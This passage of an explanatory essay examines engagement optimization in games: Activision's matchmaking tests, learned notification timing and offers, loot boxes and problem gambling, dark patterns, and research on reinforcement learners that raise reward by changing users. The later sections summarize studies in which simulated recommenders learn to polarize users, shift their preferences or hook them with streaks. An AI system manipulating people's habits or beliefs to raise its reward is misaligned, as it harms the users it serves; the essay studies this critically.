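Activision gave a broader denial in *An Inside Look at Matchmaking* (2024). It said *Call of Duty* multiplayer matchmaking did not consider how often or how much people play, that spending had no influence, and that general matchmaking did not use bots. It listed connection quality as the most important factor and waiting time as the second, with skill among several others.

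If the denial is accurate, it rules out a matchmaker like EOMM, which needs each player's history to predict their risk of leaving, and the use of the patented method in that game. But it covers only what the software uses to form a match, not how the company chooses the software's settings. According to Activision's white paper, the company judges its tests partly by how long people continue to play, along with quitting, surveys and match results. Choosing settings this way also optimizes for engagement, even if the matchmaker never uses anyone's playing time. In this case, it favoured fairer matches for most players.

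Activision also keeps its tests secret while they are running. It did not tell players about the 2024 experiment, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). The company's reason is that people who knew about a test might behave differently or give different feedback. That is a sound scientific reason not to announce a test in advance, but the secrecy meant players could not refuse a month of worse matches.

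Some companies report using engagement to choose opponents directly. Researchers at the Chinese company NetEase designed *EnMatch* to raise engagement in team games, and report deploying it in two games. This is stronger evidence of commercial use than a patent or a simulation. It does not show that the system makes some players lose so that others will stay, because EnMatch was also designed to keep matches fair. *Level Up*, an earlier model fitted to data from a large game company, also chooses matches to maximize play, but fitting a model to past data is not the same as running it on live players.

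### Skill matching after the test

Activision later moved away from the policy its test had supported. *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* launched in November 2025 with most of its multiplayer playlists in an "Open" category that gave skill minimal weight. Only one was in the "Standard" category, where skill was an important factor, according to Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025). The developer, Treyarch, said it wanted to give players a more varied experience, according to PC Gamer's *Black Ops 7 will finally ditch aggressive skill-based matchmaking*.

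According to a Call of Duty summary of the white paper, Activision had earlier warned that low- and mid-skill players would be unlikely to join a single playlist without skill matching, leaving it mainly to strong players. Making looser matching the default avoids that problem but exposes weaker players to the mismatches that had driven some of them away in the test.

The white paper predicted that removing skill from matchmaking entirely would make the player population "erode rapidly in the span of a few months". *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports that the company reduced the role of skill in *Black Ops 7* even further in July 2026, about eight months after the game came out. The company probably would not have done this if players had been leaving rapidly. But the game had only minimized the role of skill rather than removed it, and the company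 may have accepted losing some weaker players to satisfy its most committed ones.

The next game, *Modern Warfare 4*, changed the policy again and launched in October 2026 without an open playlist (Highton, 2026, *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist*). Within days, some players claimed that the developers had turned up skill matching, and the developer Joe Cecot responded that there was no "perfecting" it (GAMINGbible, 2026, *Call of Duty devs slap back at players*). The two games differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their player numbers to show which policy keeps more people playing. A randomized test within one game, with results reported separately for weak and strong players, could show this.

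## Running events, rewards and offers

Difficulty and matchmaking shape a round once a player has started it. Between rounds, the staff who run a live game give players reasons to open the game today, return tomorrow and spend money. Learning software now chooses some of those reasons and when each player sees them.

### One week in a live game

Imagine a farming game in which people grow crops and belong to small clubs. The table follows one player through a week.

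| Day | What the player sees | What it relies on | How the studio can measure its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Free coins for opening the game | Habit | Rounds played after collecting the coins, with and without the reward |
| Tuesday | A warning that a nine-day streak ends at midnight | Loss aversion | Returns compared with players who got no warning; departures after a broken streak |
| Wednesday | A notification that the crops are ready | Habit, convenience | Extra visits compared with players who got no message |
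| Thursday | A discounted bundle, for 24 hours | Fear of missing out | Spending over several months |
| Friday | A weekend event with a shared club prize | Social duty | Play before, during and after the event |
| Saturday | A paid chest with random contents | Uncertain reward | Spending, and how few players supply it |
| Sunday | The season-pass rewards still to unlock | Reluctance to waste past effort | Play and spending among everyone offered the pass |

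Loss aversion means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. A season pass, or battle pass, is a series of rewards that players unlock by playing over several weeks, with better rewards for those who pay.

These mechanics are very common in some markets. *Playing to Pay* (Lee, Imteyaz and Savage, 2025) examined 40 of the top-grossing mobile games in South Korea and found daily login rewards in 38, loot boxes in 37 and battle passes in 31, while 26 used ties between players to encourage play and spending. The researchers played each game for two to four hours and watched videos of the longer role-playing games. They took the psychological explanations from earlier research and did not test them on players, so the third column of the table is best read as hypotheses, and someone who collects a reward every day may simply enjoy playing daily.

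These effects are easy to mismeasure. A login reward raises logins even if people take the coins and leave. Season-pass buyers play more than other people, but many of them bought the pass because they already played a lot. A fair comparison is between everyone who was offered the pass and a randomly chosen holdout group that wasn't. An event may only bring forward play that would have happened the following week. Club members influence each other, so the studio has to randomize events by club rather than by player.

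### Choosing when to send a message

Zynga, the company behind *FarmVille*, has published the software it uses to pick the time of day for each player's notifications. *RL Bakery*, by Halina, Ben Ayed and colleagues, describes a system that each day collects the previous day's states, actions and rewards, retrains its agent on them and generates new message times for millions of users. The software supports both contextual bandits and full reinforcement learning. *RL Bakery* does not report which reward Zynga uses for notifications or how much the system improved on a fixed schedule.

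A bandit version is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the reward is 1 if the player opens the game within two hours of the message, and 0 otherwise. Among players who usually play in the evening, noon messages have so far brought back 24 of 200 people (12%) and 7 p.m. messages 25 of 200 (12.5%), so the bandit favours 7 p.m. Today it sends 100 more messages at 7 p.m., and 8 people return. The new estimate for 7 p.m. is

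0.125 + (100/300) × (0.08 − 0.125) = 0.11.

The fraction 100/300 is today's share of the evidence. Noon now leads by one percentage point, so most of these players will get their message at noon tomorrow. That could easily be a mistake, because the margin of error on 8 returns out of 100 is about five percentage points. Bandit algorithms therefore keep trying options that are slightly behind. In Thompson sampling, a common method, the software randomly draws a value for each option from the range that is plausible given the data, then picks the option with the highest draw. It therefore still tries a close runner-up often, but rarely tries an option that is clearly worse.

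The reward in this example also counts every return as an effect of the message. If 10% of these players would have opened the game anyway, a noon message adds two visits per hundred, not twelve. In *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) report a much larger rise in app opens from notifications than in overall activity. They work for aampe, which sells the messaging system they tested, and the customer was a delivery app rather than a game. The trial covered 8.8 million lapsed users, with 90% assigned to the learning system and 10% to the app's usual messages. In the first four months, the learning system increased the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification by 65.3%, days with any recorded engagement by 2.8%, and days with a purchase or similar action by 0.3%. Notifications probably account for only a small part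 of all visits, so a large rise in opens can add little to overall activity.

Maximizing message opens can even reduce what the company cares about. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* shows this with simulated data. The proxy and the real goal had a correlation of 0.77 across users, but they ranked the available messages in exactly opposite orders. The policy that maximized the proxy did 50% worse on the real goal than choosing messages at random. Something similar could happen in a game, where opens and purchases go together because keen players open every message and also buy things. The message "You have a mystery prize!" may still get the most opens and the fewest purchases, because the prize disappoints people. In the live system behind the paper, at the online marketplace Thumbtack, the ranking of five messages also looked largely reversed, though five are too few to be sure.

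### Choosing what to offer, and when

King, which makes *Candy Crush Saga*, used to wait a fixed number of days before showing a player a discount. *Development of an End-to-end Machine Learning System* (Varelas, Bonan and colleagues, 2023) describes its replacement, a neural network that estimates the chance that a player will make their next purchase on each of the coming days. A player who has bought nothing becomes eligible for an offer on the day the running total of those chances reaches 50%. With daily chances of 10%, 15%, 20% and 20%, that is the fourth day. In effect, the system holds back the discount while a full-price purchase is still fairly likely, then shows it to players who have gone longer than expected without buying.

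The network picked the right day 41% of the time, compared with 39% for a rule that used the most common day in each of three groups of players. In a live test, the network raised one important business metric by 20% over that rule. King does not name the metric, so readers can learn little about players from the figure. Staff still chose which items went into the offer and where it appeared.

Other companies let the software decide more. *Using reinforcement learning to optimize IAP offer recommendations in mobile games* (Castro, 2021) describes a system at Wildlife Studios that chooses sequences of offers to maximize long-run revenue. According to Hyperight, Rovio, the maker of *Angry Birds*, built a tool called "Personalized rules" that uses reinforcement learning to pick a variant of a feature for each player instead of giving everyone the same one. In a survey Julian Runge reported in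 Deconstructor of Fun's *Pricing Starter Packs*, 70% of respondents considered personalized offers and prices essential to success in free-to-play games, and 53.7% had tried them.

Optimizers can also personalize advertising. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, reports that the studio Halfbrick used the platform's optimizer to decide when and how often players saw full-screen ads. Ads per user rose from 3.4 to 4.2 and revenue per daily player rose 16%, with no effect on engagement, retention or ratings. Firebase describes this as a better experience for players, but the results show that players saw about 24% more ads and otherwise behaved as before. The unchanged ratings are weak evidence of unchanged satisfaction, since Halfbrick also used the optimizer to time the prompt that asks for a rating.

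*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* is the fullest recent account from an operator. It describes a system that Dream11 launched across its whole fantasy-sports platform in May 2025. Because of the risks, staff at first let the bandit change only the number of entries in some contests. For each of four groups of contests, it could raise, lower or keep that number, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. Its reward counted only the difference from the standard catalogue, so it excluded what enthusiasts would have spent anyway. Where the system had too little data about one kind of user, it used estimates for a broader group.

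Revenue, meaning the entry fees people paid, rose by 0.42% in the trial and 0.51% after the full launch. The number of daily users did not change significantly in either, although engagement and retention made up half the weight in the reward. The paper's abstract also mentions better user satisfaction, but its results cover only revenue and daily users.

Dream11's caution is typical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies confine reinforcement learning to a narrow part of a decision and keep their existing controls around it. People still write the messages, set the prices, choose the reward and decide what the software may change. Jeunen and colleagues tested a system with less of that human work. After four months, marketers stopped supplying new material, and the system kept learning from a fixed library for another seven. The gain in days with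 engagement fell from 2.8% to 2.4%, and the gain in purchases became too small to distinguish from zero. Performance held steady for about four months and then began to fall, perhaps because people tired of the same material, though the season or the mix of users may also have contributed.

### Six months of discounts

Marketing research gives companies good reason to be wary of discounts, since customers may wait for the next sale, stock up while prices are low or conclude that the product is worth less. *Why Free-to-Play Apps Can Ignore the Old Rules About Cutting Prices* (Waikar, 2022) describes an experiment that Julian Runge, Jonathan Levav and Harikesh Nair ran at a company whose managers disagreed about discounts. They used a mobile game in which people build a city by solving puzzles. The company randomly assigned more than 160,000 new players either to a control group without promotions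 or to groups that received discounted bundles of in-game currency every two weeks, starting on installation, after 25 days or after 50 days. The researchers followed all the players for six months.

Promotions increased the share of players who bought something by 37% and revenue by nearly 24%. The average paying player therefore spent roughly a tenth less than in the control group, and the extra money came from having more buyers. The researchers found no sign that people delayed purchases until the next sale. Virtual currency costs nothing to produce, so every discounted sale is still profit, and players can use the currency at once. Runge also argues that a purchase makes the free part of the game more enjoyable, which gives people a reason to buy again.

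Offering discounts from the first day produced the most buyers, but there was some evidence that waiting 25 days produced the most revenue in the longer run. A bandit algorithm rewarded for first purchases would therefore offer discounts immediately, but it might wait if it were rewarded for six months of revenue instead.

This is unusually strong evidence about sales because it comes from a half-year randomized test. But everyone in a group got discounts on the same schedule, so the test does not show what happens when software offers each person a discount when they are least able to refuse. It also did not measure whether buyers were glad they had made their purchases. Runge suggests that companies could release purchased goods gradually to give people a reason to keep using the app. That might raise retention, but it would withhold something the player had already paid for.

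### Loot boxes and gambling

The chest in Saturday's row of the table is a loot box. Some loot boxes combine an uncertain reward with pressure not to waste earlier spending. In *Lineage 2M*, according to Lee and colleagues, players need ten different parts to make one powerful item, and the parts are worth nothing until they have all ten. Real odds can be much worse, but even if every draw produced one of the ten parts with equal probability, a full set would take 29 draws on average, including 10 for the last part.

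In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 players and found that those who spent more on loot boxes had more severe gambling problems. The effect size, η², was 0.054, meaning that differences in one measure accounted for about 5% of the variation in the other. For other in-game purchases, it was only 0.004. Participants knew the study was about loot boxes when they joined, which might have attracted people with strong feelings on the subject. In *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2019) surveyed another 1,172 players who did not know the study's aim and found almost the same effect, 0.051. They also withdrew a much larger figure, 37.7%, from the first paper's conclusions, explaining in *Correction* (2019) that it came from a test in an earlier draft.

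The link between loot boxes and problem gambling may be stronger among the young. *Adolescents and loot boxes* found an η² of 0.120 in older teenagers, and those who had bought loot boxes in the past month scored more than twice as high for problem gambling as those who had not. The paper calls this an order of magnitude larger than the link between problem gambling and alcohol dependence, but its figure for that link is 0.06, half as large. A meta-analysis cited in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* put the correlation between loot box spending and problem gambling at 0.26, equivalent to about 7% of the variation.

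Researchers broadly accept that loot boxes and problem gambling are linked, but they disagree about the cause. *Beyond loot boxes* sets out three possibilities. Loot boxes may lead players into gambling, people who already have gambling problems may spend more on loot boxes, or a third factor may produce both. Impulsivity is one candidate. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1* reports a survey of 1,495 loot box buyers and 1,223 players who bought other items. Risky use of loot boxes was associated with impulsivity, problem gambling, distress and lower well-being. The data supported 15 of the 23 predictions the researchers had registered in advance.

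All the studies in *Loot box engagement*, a review of the research, questioned people only once, so they could not establish whether loot box use or gambling came first. Researchers can establish the order by following players who do not yet gamble, but an impulsive person might start using loot boxes first and gambling later without one causing the other.

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared players' spending in *Heroes of the Storm* before and after the game stopped selling loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent less afterward, although they could have moved their money to other items. This suggests that something about loot boxes in particular drew their money. However, with a stricter correction for multiple tests, the fall was no longer significant in one of the analyses, and a before-and-after comparison of one game cannot rule out other reasons for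 spending less.

The evidence that people with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes is therefore stronger than the evidence that loot boxes cause those problems. Whether regulators should treat loot boxes as gambling is a separate dispute. Software trained on spending that directs loot box offers to the heaviest buyers will reach people with gambling problems more often than if it chose players at random, even if its data contains no information about gambling. A correlation of 0.26 is far too weak, though, to tell which individuals have a problem.

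### What counts as a dark pattern

*Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) defines a pattern as dark if a game's creator uses it intentionally to cause players negative experiences, against their best interests and without their consent. Neither unpleasantness nor deception is enough on its own to make a pattern dark. People choose to play frightening and very hard games. *Eternal Darkness* shows fake error messages and appears to delete saved files, but this is meant to scare players who want to be scared.

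Zagal and colleagues sort dark patterns by what players lose:

- **Time.** Grinding makes people repeat tedious tasks to extend the game. Playing by appointment makes them return at hours the game sets, as in *FarmVille*, where unharvested crops wither.
- **Money.** Pay to skip sells a way past a tedious stretch, and monetized rivalries sell an advantage over other players.
- **Social capital.** A social pyramid scheme rewards players for recruiting their friends.

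The same mechanic can be harmless in another game. Some Pokémon appear only at night, but players can finish those games without them. Zagal and colleagues also leave out gambling, because a gambler has presumably made an informed choice. That reasoning is weaker when the player is a child or when a loot box's odds are undisclosed.

*Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"* (Deterding, Stenros and Montola, 2020) objects that the taxonomy makes darkness depend on what designers intend and players accept, yet labels particular features dark in themselves. The paper also argues that the taxonomy is based on its authors' own tastes, with a bias against the casual free-to-play games of the time, and offers no data on what players find objectionable. Grinding supports this point, since *PowerWash Simulator* consists almost entirely of repetitive cleaning and people buy it for that.

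A later study, *Level Up or Game Over* (Niknejad, Mildner and colleagues, 2024), counted dark patterns using ratings from a website where players report the ones they see in mobile games. Of the 1,496 games with ratings, only 161 (10.76%) had no reported dark patterns. Even games that the site classed as "healthy" averaged about four reports of monetary patterns, against 31 for "dark" games. These averages count reports, so a game with many raters will score higher than one with the same design and few raters. The site also listed another 50,000 or so games that nobody had rated, and its visitors are likely to look up games that annoy them. The study is therefore better evidence that players widely notice these patterns than of what share of all games contain them.

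### Dark patterns that nobody planned

Zagal and colleagues write that dark patterns do not happen by mistake. Niknejad and colleagues treat intention as secondary and focus on the consequences for users, which is more useful when software makes the choice.

Suppose crops in the farming game wither at 9 p.m. A message at 8 p.m. brings back 15 of every 100 players, who harvest their crops for free. A message at 10 p.m. brings back only 9, but one of them pays a dollar to revive the dead crops. A bandit rewarded for visits learns to send the message at 8, while one rewarded for revenue learns to send it at 10, after the crops have died. Nobody at the studio has to plan this. It can result from one designer making crops wither to add tension, another selling revivals as a convenience for busy people, and an analyst choosing revenue as the reward.

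The bandit could find this combination only because people had given it all the parts. A system like Dream11's, which could change only the size of contests, cannot produce a false deadline. The more messages, prices, timers and penalties a system can combine, the harder it is for staff to review every combination in advance. None of the operators described above reports a case like the withered crops, but none publishes which messages or offers its system learned to send to which players, so outsiders can't tell how often such cases occur.

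Convenience or fun is often the better explanation. An evening message may work because people are home then. Players who buy a discounted bundle get something they wanted for less, and a club event can be the most enjoyable part of the week because friends turn up.

A studio can often find out whether players are responding to pressure by removing the pressure and keeping everything else. It could still send the reminder but stop the crops from withering, or keep the discount but drop the deadline. If as many people return or buy, they were responding to the reminder or the price. If far fewer do, the threat of loss was probably responsible. Loot boxes are harder to test this way. If a studio sold the contents of the chest at a listed price and revenue fell, players might have been buying out of compulsion or because they enjoyed the surprise. Deterding and colleagues, despite their objections,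 think regret is a good starting point for judging such designs. A week after the sale, the studio could easily ask a random sample of buyers whether they would make the same purchase again.

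## Predicting when the reward favours changing the player

The farming-game bandit treated players as fixed and learned which messages they responded to. A system that interacts with the same people for months can also raise its reward by changing their habits, beliefs or tastes. People may return more often because the levels have improved or because they now feel uneasy about missing a day, and the visits look the same in the logs either way.

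Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. Such a shift can be welcome, as when drivers hear a collision alarm and avoid the crash, which changes the alarm's own data. Problems arise when designers want the system to raise its score in one way but it can also do so in another.

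The shift can also come from a change in who plays. Suppose half of a game's players play for 20 minutes a day and the other half for an hour. If the first group leaves, average playing time rises from 40 minutes to 60, even though no one plays more than before and total playing time falls by a quarter. A system rewarded for average playing time would therefore earn a higher reward by driving casual players away.

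### A casual player and a streak

Simple arithmetic can show whether a reward favours changing the player. Suppose a fun level yields a reward of 1.0 a day from a casual player. The software could instead pressure the player with a streak that resets after one missed day. The streak yields only 0.8 today, but it makes the player habitual, and a habitual player yields 1.3 every day from then on.

With a discount factor of γ, the fun level is worth 1/(1 − γ) and pressure is worth 0.8 + 1.3γ/(1 − γ), whether or not the player likes the new habit. When γ is 0.9, the fun level is worth 10 and pressure is worth 12.5, so the reward favours pressure. The two are equal when γ is 0.4, and below that the reward favours the fun level.

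The last column of the table adds a 1% chance each day that a habitual player quits, while casual players never quit.

| Discount factor | Fun level | Pressure | Pressure, with 1% quitting a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 129.5 | 65.5 |

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* recommends the usual remedy for short-term metrics, which is to look further ahead. This can discourage pressure only if some players quit; otherwise, a longer horizon strengthens the case for pressure. If 1% quit each day, pressure earns more reward when the discount factor γ is between about 0.4 and 0.97, and the fun level earns more outside that range. A studio looking ten days ahead (γ = 0.9) would therefore choose pressure, while one looking a hundred days ahead (γ = 0.99)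 would choose the fun level.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why a longer horizon can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to change people. It lets training find strategies that take many steps, and it allows later reward to make up for reward lost while changing someone. But it also lets training account for delayed harm, such as the trust a website loses by showing clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. In the paper's hypothetical example, a longer horizon also lets a recommender discover how to make users addicted. Whether real recommenders find such strategies is still an open question.

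Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version of the streak example. It applies when a person can be in one of two states, the change is permanent and chance plays no part. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss of reward happens only once. The streak example meets this condition, with an average reward of 1.3 after the change and at most 1.0 without it.

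Real habits may not last. *The ABC of digital health* (2026) cites experiments in which streaks, points and competition raised engagement in the short run but crowded out people's own motivation, which they needed to keep going once the rewards stopped. Suppose the streak breaks and the player settles at 0.7 a day, below where they started. With γ at 0.9, pressuring the player still earns more discounted reward if the habit lasts at least eight days.

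A studio could measure these quantities before it trains anything. It could give a random group of players the streak for two weeks, then move everyone to the same fixed version of the game and compare how much the two groups play. The version has to be fixed because software that keeps learning can distort the result. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a temporary campaign can raise engagement permanently without changing anyone's tastes, because the recommender learns from it what people already liked.

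### Drawing the paths to the reward

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes another check that needs no training. Designers draw a causal influence diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect and on to the reward. In a news recommender, one path runs from the recommendation to the user's click and then to the reward, as the designers intended. A second path runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore later rewards.

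Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward through the second path. A trained system "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, it acts differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions.

Nearly every live game has a path through the player's habits, so the diagram will rarely rule out an incentive to change the player. It also doesn't show how strong each effect is. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that systems tend to have an incentive to change people when they can do so easily. Software that can only move a notification from noon to 7 p.m. probably has little to gain from changing anyone.

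Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users with different political leanings to see whether a learner would exploit the second path. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a 75% chance.

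The reinforcement learner learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring a user's leanings, then mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which polarized the user. In the second half, it showed the articles that the user now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were absent from its training. It could not polarize the centrist, so it recommended what that user already preferred.

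Kasirzadeh and Evans put the polarizing effect into the simulation themselves, although they based it on research into social media. The harmful policy also gained little over a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. They find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the harmful policy when a safer one was nearly as good. For designers, this is partly good news, because ruling out the harmful policy would have reduced engagement only slightly.

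### Estimating how far players would move

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to measure how a system would change users' preferences before a company releases it. To learn how preferences change, they train a model on records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. They then run the new system on simulated users and compare the resulting preferences with the users' initial preferences and with those they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

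The table scores the items that users chose under each system, first by the preferences they ended up with and then by each baseline.

| System | Preferences under the system | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system earned more engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. A company that tracked only engagement would have seen a 31% improvement. The short-horizon system also changed users' preferences, though less.

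Carroll and colleagues calculated these numbers with perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When they estimated the scores from past choices instead, they underestimated how far the long-horizon system had shifted users, but still ranked it below a version with a penalty for such shifts. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase the reward, by making users with certain preferences easier to predict. Real players may differ in ways that no simulation includes. *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested language models with both real and simulated users, found that the simulated users were more alike than the real ones and that their feedback developed differently over a conversation.

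### How short-sighted learners can favour long-term change

Krueger and colleagues show that training a system only on immediate rewards can fail to remove the incentive to change the player, even if looking ahead creates that incentive. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if it does so. Training only on immediate rewards leaves the incentive present and is meant to keep it from being revealed.

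They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own past choices. Defecting gains half a point now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round. Like the streak, cooperating means a small loss now and a larger gain later. A learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect, and ordinary ones nearly always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners often began to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the selection process copied them.

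A studio does something similar when it runs 20 versions of a rule, drops the worst four each week and copies the best four. Suppose one version uses streaks, another uses fun levels, and the studio judges both only by engagement on the last day of the week. By then the streak players have formed a habit, so their version scores 1.3, against 1.0 for the fun levels. An A/B test that counts total engagement favours the streak version after two days, by 2.1 to 2.0.

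This can also happen without selection. In three of five runs, a single learner using a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, even though its discount factor was zero. It tended to repeat its last choice, so cooperation often followed cooperation, and it credited today's choice with some of the reward that yesterday's had produced. Software that can't tell which players already have a habit could make the same mistake. Sending a streak reminder every day would appear to yield an average of 1.25 over the first ten days, although the immediate effect on a new player is a loss.

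Retraining can also extend the horizon. Suppose a model predicts how much a player will play over the 30 days after each possible action, and the software picks the action with the highest prediction. The software makes one choice at a time, but it picks pressure because the predicted total is 38.5, compared with 30 for fun. Carroll and colleagues prove that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system leads to the same policy as full reinforcement learning, if its predictions become accurate enough. They caution that real environments keep changing and that companies often filter or reorder a model's choices.

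Researchers call it performative prediction when a model's predictions change what it is predicting, as when a route planner sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it jams (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that in such cases plain retraining can settle on a much worse model than the best one available. Retraining can therefore produce long-horizon behaviour, but a company can't be sure whether it will find the policy with the most engagement.

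Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing a topic increased users' interest in it, and users who disliked the top story came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers built both kinds of drift into the simulation, so the results show that selection among learners can speed up drift, but they don't measure how much drift occurs on real sites.

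### Four conditions for drift

None of this work shows a commercial game learning to change its players. It does suggest when a designer should expect a system to learn to do so:

1. The action is available. Most mobile games already contain daily rewards, which Lee and colleagues describe as a way to build a routine and expose players to more chances to spend.
2. The effect is observable. The player's later behaviour has to appear in the data. Designers can't easily hide it, because the system needs records of past responses to learn anything useful.
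3. The reward credits the action. This can happen through a discount factor, a 30-day metric or a studio's habit of keeping whichever version wins.
4. Training explores the action for long enough. A bandit that tries the streak on each player for one day will see only the 0.8.

The learner must also be good enough to find the pattern. In the news simulation, selection increased drift only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, and it reduced drift among less accurate ones. Blocking any one of the four conditions should make systematic drift unlikely, though a system can still change people by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) also proposes objectives that remove the incentive to change people.

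### Good games change people too

Most good games change their players' tastes, and this is not wrong in itself. Chess players come to enjoy endgames that once bored them, and many people are glad that a difficult game taught them patience.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary cases. In the first, a recommender shows conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them at first but welcomes them once he believes them. In the second, an AI trainer urges Diana to exercise when she is tired. She objects, but once she feels energetic she is glad of it and wants the trainer to continue. The actions, rewards and changes in the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula based only on these quantities can't rule out the conspiracy theories without also ruling out the trainer.

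Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot helping a player in the cooking game *Overcooked*. The player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but doing a task makes the player like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a robot rewarded for the player's enjoyment at each moment might block the plates until the player gives in and starts carrying onions. A robot rewarded according to the player's original tastes would instead stop the player from ever carrying onions. The researchers compared eight possible objectives. Each one either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing.

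*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that preferences change and proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift them. Speed seems a poor guide for games, since a good tutorial can change a player in an hour, while a streak may take weeks. Asking players in advance whether they want the change would be more useful. Many would agree to become better at chess, but few to feel anxious about missing a day. Changing players is not wrong in itself, but a reward based on engagement does not distinguish changes they would agree to from changes they would not.

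### Whether players would adapt or leave

Players may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their original opinions. In the long run, the recommendations stop affecting their opinions directly, and under some conditions these users are better off even though they consume less. But people can resist only if they notice the influence, which is hard when a game hides its adjustments.

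Players who dislike the pressure can quit, and if enough of them do, the pressure lowers the system's reward. The quitting rate at which this happens depends on the system's horizon. In the streak example with γ at 0.9, the system favours pressure unless habitual players have more than about a 3% chance of quitting each day. At 3% a day, 60% of them would be gone within a month. With γ at 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.3% a day.

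Players who stay may not object to being changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of AI assistants sometimes gave good ratings to conversations that risked weakening their control over their own beliefs or choices. If a game has changed what a player wants, that player's approval is weak evidence that the change was good for them.

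## Training characters and chatbots on engagement

The systems described so far choose from a list of boards, opponents, messages or prices that people wrote. A character that runs on a language model (software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) writes its own lines. Dream11's bandit had 81 possible actions, while a character with just ten plausible choices for each word of a twenty-word reply has 10²⁰ possible replies. Some of those replies flatter the player, make them feel guilty about leaving, hint at a secret or appeal to their attachment. Designers don't have to add these replies, because people do all of these things in the text the model learned from.

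Players also tell a character things that game logs rarely contain, such as that they are lonely or short of money. Many say goodbye before they leave, which gives a chatbot a chance to respond that a puzzle game doesn't have when a player closes it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

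A few commercial games already have such characters. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to *Fortnite* who could talk aloud with players. Krafton's life simulation *inZOI*, which came out in early access the same year, can use a small language model to plan what its characters do. Neither release is evidence that anyone trained a game character on engagement. Researchers have learned much more from companion apps, such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai, where people chat with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Their findings may not apply to a game character who sells swords or joins a team for one match.

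### Scoring replies by whether people keep talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually direct example of optimizing a chatbot for engagement, from Chai Research. Chatbots were much weaker then than they are now. The researchers started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

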